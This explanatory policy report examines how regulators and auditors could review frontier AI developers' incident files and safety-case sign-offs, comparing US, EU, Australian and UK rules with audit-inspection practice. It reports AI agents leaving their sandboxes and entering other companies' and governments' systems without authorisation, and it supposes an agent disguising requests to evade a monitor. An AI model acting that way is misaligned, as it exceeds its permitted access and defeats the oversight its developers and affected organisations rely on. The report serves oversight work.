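# Outside review of AI developers' incident reports and safety-case decisions

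## What outside reviewers examine, and why they work from samples

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of their decisions matter a good deal to people outside the company. When a model has done something it should not have, the developer decides whether the event counts as an incident and whom to tell about it. Before training a model further or releasing it, the developer decides whether the argument for the model's safety is good enough. Outside review means having these decisions examined by someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an auditor, a government testing institute or a group of independent experts.

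The developer normally makes both decisions itself. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's models need a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and another before public release. The bodies that may review the outcome, the company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board, are both inside the organisation.

Who checks such decisions became a pressing question in the summer of 2026. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly survey by the law firm Fladgate, reports that in July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that by the end of September Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed containment failures. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health statistics portal in June, and the public learned of it on 23 September.

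### What counts as an incident

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit people had set on it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable risk of it. Legal definitions are narrower and vary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and used one based on harm alone. They count near-misses as incidents that could have caused harm but did not.

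In October 2026, NIST (the US federal standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) published voluntary guidance about AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions through software tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action.

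The two definitions classify the same events differently. If an agent breaks out of its test environment but damages nothing, the event is a control incident under the agencies' definition and at most a near-miss under Wei and Heim's. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to swindle a company, the event is a harm event under Wei and Heim's definition but not a control incident, because the model did what its user told it to do. The co-founder of a security firm, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, considers it a blind spot that the agencies' definition excludes agents hijacked by malicious text. A reviewer therefore has to establish which definition a developer was using before deciding that it misclassified an event.

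### From the first alert to a closed incident file

Larkfield, an invented frontier developer, is training a model to write and repair software. Thousands of copies work as agents on programming tasks inside sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Before training began, staff wrote a risk assessment, and leadership recorded that it accepted the risk. Staff also wrote the instructions that tell the agents what is in scope and what is off limits. A reviewer could later ask for all of these records, which matter because nobody can tell whether an agent exceeded its limits without knowing what those limits were.

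One night in March, a monitor flags an agent that has used a misconfigured software mirror to send requests to another company's server. The alert and the duty engineer's acknowledgement are both time-stamped, and the gap between them is itself evidence. Under guidelines OpenAI issued in September 2026, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's summary for a Chinese financial news site.

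The engineer stops the agent, pauses others like it, and writes a triage note with a severity score. This note may be both the shortest record of the event and the most important. If the engineer writes "configuration fault, no further action", Larkfield never opens an incident file, and a reviewer who asks only for incident files will not learn of the event.

Suppose the engineer does escalate it. Larkfield now has to preserve evidence, and the agencies' guidance is fairly specific about what to keep, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out. The list includes:

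- the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies from earlier in training;
- sandbox and network logs, with the actions and tool calls that the system rejected as well as those it let through;
- tamper-resistant, time-stamped records of the agent's reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working through a task.

Larkfield's investigators then write up what happened. The agencies advise that humans verify the key facts, that models from a different family cross-check them, and that investigators look for similar agents that did the same thing or got through the same gap.

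The reporting decision comes next, and is the first of the two decisions that an outside reviewer cares about most. Larkfield's lawyers and its head of safety write a memorandum on whether any law requires a report, to whom and by when, and whether the company will report voluntarily if none does. The file also holds copies of the notice Larkfield sent to the company whose server the agent reached and of any report it made to the government. Discussing the event with other developers does not replace a report to the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) uses "incident reporting" only for formal notification to a designated government body, and treats the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments as a separate activity.

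Before training resumes, Larkfield repairs the sandbox and replays the agent's recorded actions against it to see whether the new controls would have caught them. An executive signs a recovery decision that states what risk remains. The team writes an after-action report and closes the file. Since the agencies' practices are voluntary, a reviewer cannot assume that a real developer will have all of these records. A missing record does not prove bad faith, but it limits what anyone can conclude about the decision.

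### From a draft safety case to a signed release

By July Larkfield wants to release the model to business customers, and its safety team drafts a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method came into formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case has a top-level claim, which for Larkfield is that the model will not cause serious harm when customers use it as a coding assistant. Narrower claims should together establish the top-level one, and test results, logs and expert judgements support the narrower claims.

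AI developers have only begun to work this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Reviewers may therefore receive documents that are much less rigorous than a textbook safety case.

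For its release, Larkfield borrows the steps that OpenAI set out for training runs. A colleague from outside the drafting team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and sets out both in a dissent report. The team replies in writing. The safety case, the dissent and the reply then go to a panel of senior leaders. In OpenAI's version, as 卜 describes it, the panel consists of a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

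The process ends with the sign-off, the recorded decision by a named person or body to accept a safety case and go ahead. A useful record identifies the versions of the model and the safety case, the date, the people who approved, and any conditions they attached. Without the version numbers, a reviewer could not tell whether the leaders approved the same model that customers received.

The two files are also relevant to each other. Larkfield's safety case relies partly on the claim that its sandboxes hold, and the March incident is evidence against that claim. If the safety case omits the incident, or the dissenter never heard of it, the reviewer has found something they would have missed by reading either file alone.

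### How deep a review goes

The shallowest form of review checks that a document exists. A regulator could confirm in an afternoon that Larkfield's release has a safety case, a dissent report and a signature. This check is quick enough to do for every release by every developer, and it catches companies that skip a step, but it may not establish much more. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its creators understood the system, but that two developments have weakened that link: pressure to decide quickly, and AI-generated documents, which can look coherent even if no one understood the matter. A published safety case may not even have played a part in the decision. Six outside reviewers examined one that Google DeepMind had published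 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

To judge whether a decision was sound, a reviewer has to re-examine the file behind it. Professional regulators call this practice review. They take a sample of a practitioner's or firm's past files and examine how the practitioner handled each one. For Larkfield's March incident, a reviewer would read the network logs alongside the triage note and ask whether a competent engineer, knowing what the duty engineer knew that night, could have given the same severity score. For the release, the reviewer would go through the safety case and look for reasons to doubt each step. The reviewer need not agree with every detail of a judgement, only find it reasonable and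 properly supported.

Reviewers also examine the system that produces the files. They ask whether Larkfield's monitors would notice the next agent that behaves like the one in March, whether the duty engineer has time to look into an alert at night, who chooses the dissenter, and whether any leader has ever used the veto. Part of OpenAI's first programme of embedded assessors, which began in November 2026, addresses questions of this kind. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the research organisation Apollo Research will test, among other things, whether reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. This matters for incident files because a developer cannot open a file on an event that its monitors missed.

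Reviewers should read files as well as examine the system. A company can have admirable procedures on paper and ignore them under a deadline, and a reviewer would see that in the files.

### When the review takes place

Under prior approval, an activity may not start until an authority agrees. Larkfield would submit its safety case, and if the authority never answered, Larkfield could not release the model. Under notice with a power to object, Larkfield would tell the authority, say, thirty days before release and could go ahead if it heard nothing. Under inspection afterwards, Larkfield would release the model when it chose, and the authority would examine the decision later, perhaps along with many others.

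The choice between prior approval, a power to object and later inspection determines who is harmed by delays and errors. Prior approval gives the authority the most power over a bad decision, but a slow or understaffed authority also holds up good ones. Later inspection causes no delay and cannot undo harm, but it can correct the developer's later decisions and give the developer a reason to take care over the present one. A power to object falls between the two, and it is of little use unless somebody has the time and skill to read the developer's notice before the objection period ends.

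In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended prior approval for high-risk AI systems, Fladgate reports. The government's AI Security Institute already tests models before or shortly after release, but this testing is voluntary, and that same month Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. Even thorough testing of this kind is not a form of prior approval, because it depends on the developer's consent.

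Release is also a late point to intervene. The agents that caused the trouble in 2026 were often still in training or under evaluation, and in those cases an authority with power only over releases would have had nothing to approve or refuse. The decision to start or continue a training run may therefore need its own review. Nobody can approve an incident in advance, but an authority could require the developer to get its agreement before resuming the work that led to the incident.

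### Why reviewers take a sample

The most obvious reason reviewers work from samples is the number of events. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents acted outside acceptable bounds, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites. If Larkfield's monitors flagged 20,000 events in a year and a reviewer needed half a day for each, reading them all would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 people working for a year. A sample of 200 would take one person less than six months.

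Safety cases are far fewer, but each takes much longer to review. Six people reviewed Google DeepMind's case externally, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They examined a single published case, with little help from the company and without its internal engineering documents, so a fuller review would presumably have taken longer. Apollo's team at OpenAI will also have six people, for four months. Repeating all of a developer's work, by rerunning every test and rereading every log, would take about as much effort as the original work and require the same computers and much the same staff.

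Qualified reviewers are probably scarce, since the same few groups work with competing developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose as embedded assessors, and it has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. A reviewer may therefore be able to read the main argument of every important safety case but still have to choose which claims to test thoroughly.

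Figures from 2026 suggest why the reviewer, rather than the developer, should choose the files. By TechRadar's count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and the article's author puts the true number at more than 80. Thirty is very few compared with the tens of thousands of events under investigation at two companies, although one account can cover many events and most of the events may be trivial. But the developers largely decided which ones the public would read about, and nobody outside can infer from 30 chosen accounts what the rest are like. If the reviewer draws the files from a complete list, the sample can support a conclusion about the files that nobody opened. It also means that Larkfield's duty engineer, writing the triage note in March, cannot know whether an outsider will one day read it.

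## What the law requires developers to submit and lets authorities do

Whether an outsider reads Larkfield's triage note depends first on what the law requires Larkfield to submit. In the United States, a company usually has to submit a short notice of a serious incident and a summary of how it assessed its risks, but it keeps the underlying files. The European Union goes further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model and have it withdrawn from the market.

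Only the first three rows of the table describe laws. The White House Accord is a pledge that six AI companies signed in September 2026. The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that President Trump created the following month, and it has told developers to report incidents. The Australian row covers plans that the government has announced but not yet put before Parliament. The New York row follows the terms that the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025.

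| Regime | Who it covers | What they report or submit | Deadline | Who receives it | Can the recipient demand more, inspect or stop anything? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents; large developers also send summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | No express power to do so | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
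| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No approval of releases; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents; signatories of the Code also submit a report on each model | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; model report by market release | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, all three | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
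| US, White House Accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Internal team and outside auditor report to a board committee | Team and auditor by 31 December 2026; committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | The company's own board committee | The Accord gives the government no such power | None |
| US, Super Intelligence Force's demand (October 2026) | AI companies | Incidents involving their models, and the remedy | Without delay; no fixed period announced | Federal government; reporting system still to be built | No new power | None specific to reporting |
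| Australia (proposed) | AI companies; threshold not settled | Safety incidents | "Time-bound"; period not settled | Australian government | Planned: independent evaluation of models | "Significant"; amount not settled |

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. Suppose Larkfield is one.

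The duty to report rests on a narrow definition. In the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
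- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

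Larkfield's March incident probably meets none of the four descriptions. The agent left its sandbox and reached another company's server, which is a control incident under the federal agencies' definition, but nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive Larkfield. If the agent's reasoning traces showed that it had disguised its requests to get past the monitor, the fourth description might apply, and Larkfield's lawyers would have to judge whether the deception demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. A reviewer who finds no report to the state therefore cannot assume that Larkfield broke the law. The memo on the reporting decision should show which of the four descriptions the lawyers considered and why they rejected each.

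When an event qualifies, Larkfield has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If Larkfield discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell the appropriate authority, which may be the police. The act does not define discovery, so Larkfield could count from the night of the alert, from the triage note, or from the day its lawyers concluded that the event met the definition. Those dates might be weeks apart, and anyone checking whether a report was on time should record all three.

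The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Larkfield may amend the report if it learns more, but the act does not require it to. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so the Office may hear about events that a developer left out.

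The Office must review the reports that developers send. The act gives it no express power to demand the incident file, visit the company or stop a training run. The attorney general can sue and could presumably obtain documents through the lawsuit, but this would be a slow way to check whether a short report was accurate.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under the act if they fail to. For a company with revenue just over the $500 million threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue per violation.

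Larkfield must also send the Office a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries matter because so many of the events of 2026 happened inside companies, before release. But the Office receives only the summary, not the full assessment. Summaries are due every three months by default, though Larkfield can set another reasonable schedule by telling the Office in writing.

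The framework that each large developer has to publish is probably more useful for judging a sign-off. It must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess risk. The company must then follow the framework. If Larkfield's framework promises a dissent report before every release, and its leaders approved the July release without one, Larkfield has violated the act even if the model was safe. A vaguer framework would leave the attorney general with much less to enforce.

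At or before release, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish these at the moment of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years, so the original should still exist if an authority later gets a court order for it. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

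California law could make voluntary federal standards enforceable. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document, binding or not, as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that declares it will follow the federal document then violates California law if it fails to do so.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the act's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. The act's provisions for verification are weaker than its provisions for trusting companies. Ziosi concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The Office's anonymised, aggregated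 annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed will not begin until 2027.

### New York, Illinois and the laws on auditors

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, including its incident-reporting duty, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms agreed in December 2025, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, whereas California gives them 15 days from discovery. A developer that takes three weeks after discovering an event to determine that it was an incident could therefore miss California's deadline but still meet New York's.

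The New York reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has gone further on outside checking by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, singles out Illinois as the state whose law includes safety audits. An auditor can look for problems that the developer did not report, which the recipient of an incident notice generally cannot do. How much an audit finds will depend on whether the auditor chooses the files. Because the requirement does not start until 2028, nobody can assume over the next year that an Illinois audit has taken place.

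According to Crowell & Moring, California laws signed in the autumn of 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, the California bill SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Under either proposal, the state would approve or register the outside checkers and leave them to judge particular models.

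### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more developers than the American laws. It applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below it.

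Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is far broader than California's and could include a chatbot error that put one patient in hospital.

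The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. A signatory makes its first report within two days of becoming aware of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death, and within 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Larkfield's March incident might fall under the five-day rule if the intrusion into the other company's server was serious enough.

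Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A provider that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The Code also calls for something close to a safety case. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it prepares a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model, the risks the company examined and the safeguards it applied, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the report and can follow the argument for release, which is not possible from a Californian summary, but the report is still the developer's own account of its tests.

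The EU differs most in its enforcement powers, which the Commission has been able to use on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through programming interfaces or source code, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for breaking the rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information.

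These powers mostly apply to models on the market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a reviewer needs to know when a model first reached European customers.

### The US federal position

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments, and no federal statute requires frontier developers to submit safety cases or report control incidents. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine frontier models before public release. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury and the departments that oversee the NSA and CISA 60 days to carry out their part of "Secure Frontier Model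 Deployment".

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies' undertakings are titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

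Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and spoke approvingly of "self-policing". The one-page document says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. None of its four layers involves sending a report to the government. An auditor who found that Larkfield had misclassified its March incident would tell Larkfield's directors, and the Accord would not oblige them to tell anyone else.

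The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence under secretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). By that count, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

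That same week, Stan reports, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". They were responding to an Anthropic test model that had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. Nobody processed the applications, and the department's systems were not compromised. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because the incident injured nobody and involved no apparent deception of Anthropic.

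The Force described reporting and remedying such incidents as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios account, notes that the account mentions no way of monitoring compliance and no penalty for companies that do not comply. Stan reports that the Force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules and that Michael still had to build the reporting system. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton cited the visa applications on 17 October as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. This implies that reporting was not yet mandatory.

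A task force can impose a legal duty on private companies only under a statute or a rule made under one. President Biden relied on such a statute in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to require reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither UA.News nor Stan reports that the Force invoked any statute.

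Kupor considers existing law sufficient. In The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI safety*, he names the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission as enforcement partners, and says the Force will develop standards for developers based on current criminal and civil law. He has also suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Legal experts doubt how well existing laws fit, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking statutes with AI models in mind.

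Laws of this kind generally punish the underlying conduct, such as breaking into a computer or misleading investors or consumers. They might well apply to a company that lied about an incident, but ordinarily not to one that reported a harmless incident three months late, even though the Force said it would not tolerate such a delay. The Force's demand carries political weight, and a company that depends on federal contracts or goodwill may treat it as binding, but a reviewer should not record a late report to the Force as a breach of law without identifying the law.

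On 3 December, administration officials met the Accord's signatories and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place. Also by that date, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding" but describes the deadlines as official.

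The dates still help an outside reviewer. If Larkfield had signed the Accord, a reviewer could ask on 1 January whether it had engaged an auditor, and ask to see the engagement letter, which would show which files the auditor may open. If the company had missed the date, it would have broken a public promise, but the Accord itself would not make that illegal.

### Australia: what is law and what is proposed

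Australia drew up its plans in response to an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered a government health statistics portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in mid-September. Officials then did a rapid review, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The government has published the recommendations but not the review's findings.

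Mandatory reporting is a proposal for the Australian government to consider, though much of the news coverage described it as already decided. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the wording. Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause. Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near-misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them. Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal law reforms, including penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply to a company if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent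 the harm.

Accepting a recommendation to consider a measure commits a government only to considering it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) states that the published review creates no new duty, sets no reporting rule and gives no start date.

Ministers have promised more than the recommendations commit them to. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they plan a dedicated AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies for breaching security duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to notify the government "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks. The government is also considering requiring companies to identify and manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout development, publish safety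 frameworks and respond to updated standards. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would require a proper way of notifying incidents. The length of the reporting period remains unclear.

The law in force is much weaker. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied instead on general privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws. The plan also established an AI Safety Institute, which IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes as an advisory body with A$30 million in funding and no statutory powers. Head Topics reports that the OpenAI agent reached the Medicare data without breaking any current law,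 and that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If Larkfield's agent entered an Australian government system in December 2026, Larkfield would face strong political pressure to report it quickly, but no AI-specific statute would set a deadline.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute that requires frontier developers to report AI incidents or submit safety cases. Its AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement and cannot compel companies to provide them.

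General law covers some events. A company responsible for a personal data breach normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If Larkfield's agent had copied customer records from the other company's server, this duty could have applied to the server's owner, to Larkfield or to both. An agent that escaped its sandbox without touching personal data would trigger no equivalent duty.

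### Does any authority approve a safety case?

None of these regimes requires a frontier developer to get an authority's approval of its safety case before training or releasing a model. They differ in how much of the safety case an authority sees and what the authority can do afterwards.

California authorities do not necessarily receive the safety case. They can read the published framework and the summaries that accompany a release, and the Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries about internal use. New York's act, as agreed, also relies on disclosure. In Illinois, an independent auditor will examine developers each year from 2028, but this check by a private firm does not amount to official approval of a model. California's auditor laws concern the auditors' standing.

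Companies that signed the Code send the EU's AI Office a model report, the nearest thing to a complete safety case. The Office does not approve the report, and a provider may put the model on the market without waiting for a response. The provider should not treat the Office's silence as consent, because the Commission can later ask for more information, test the model and have it withdrawn. In practice, the EU inspects a provider's decision after it is made and has strong powers to correct a bad one.

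The US federal government does not approve safety cases or routinely receive them. Under the Accord, a company's own board committee hears from the internal team and the auditor, and federal testing before release happens only if the developer agrees. The Force's demand concerns incidents and does not require anyone to submit a safety case.

Australia currently requires no approval before release. Ministers have proposed independent evaluation, but whether that would amount to an approval step depends on whether the 2027 bill makes developers wait for the result before release. In the UK, a parliamentary committee has recommended prior approval, but it is not a legal requirement. The AI Security Institute can only advise on the models that developers choose to show it.

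## How professional regulators review a sample of files

The European Commission can demand Larkfield's files, but its officials also need a method for judging them. Regulators of auditors, doctors and medical device makers have reviewed samples of files for decades. They differ in how they pick files and how they treat those who do badly, but they follow broadly the same routine. The American scheme for inspecting auditors is probably the best documented.

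Public companies pay accounting firms to audit their accounts. In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors' work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, supervises the board. An audit file is comparable to the file behind a model release because it holds evidence, a team's judgements about that evidence, and a signed opinion that outsiders rely on.

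### An audit inspection, step by step

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. Only six firms audit enough companies to be inspected annually. The statute, *15 USC 7214*, requires the board to examine selected audits and evaluate the firm's system of quality control. The board may select an audit that is the subject of a lawsuit.

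Inspectors first choose which audits to review, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. They pick most audits for risk, looking for companies whose accounts are more likely to contain a serious error. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), an industry body's handbook, they also consider the firm's earlier results and the inspection history of individual partners. They choose a smaller number at random, so that no audit team can assume it won't be inspected. At KPMG in 2025, for example, inspectors chose 48 audits for risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" that studies particular themes chose another four (PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026)). One of that year's themes was audit work that the firm had outsourced to offshore service centres.

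The inspectors then tell the firm which audits they want to review. By then the firm should have closed the files, because auditing standards give a team only a limited period after signing its opinion to finish assembling the documents. Inspectors read selected parts of each audit, concentrating on those that are complex, that matter most to the accounts, or in which they keep finding faults. They request the work papers (the auditors' record of what they tested and concluded) for those parts and interview the people who did the work.

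If something looks wrong, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still think there is a problem, they describe it in a written comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB decides whether the matter belongs in its report only after this exchange. The firm also sees a draft of the report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board. After the board issues the final version, the firm has up to 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings. Such requests sometimes lead to changes. For example, a notice from the PCAOB (2026) lists a report that the board updated because of an SEC determination.

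Audit firms often start correcting problems before the regulator publishes its inspection report. The firm may carry out the tests it missed, tell its client that the accounts need changing, or take steps to stop investors relying on the old opinion. Inspectors may check a sample of these corrections and, in later years, return to the same clients to see whether the weak areas have improved. A firm that fails to act risks disciplinary proceedings or criticism of its quality control. The PCAOB publishes that criticism only if the firm leaves the problem uncorrected for 12 months.

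### What counts as a deficiency

Part I.A of the inspection report covers the most serious findings. It lists audits in which the PCAOB believes the firm signed its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence to support it. Part I.B covers other breaches of the board's standards and rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules, such as a financial relationship between the auditor and the client.

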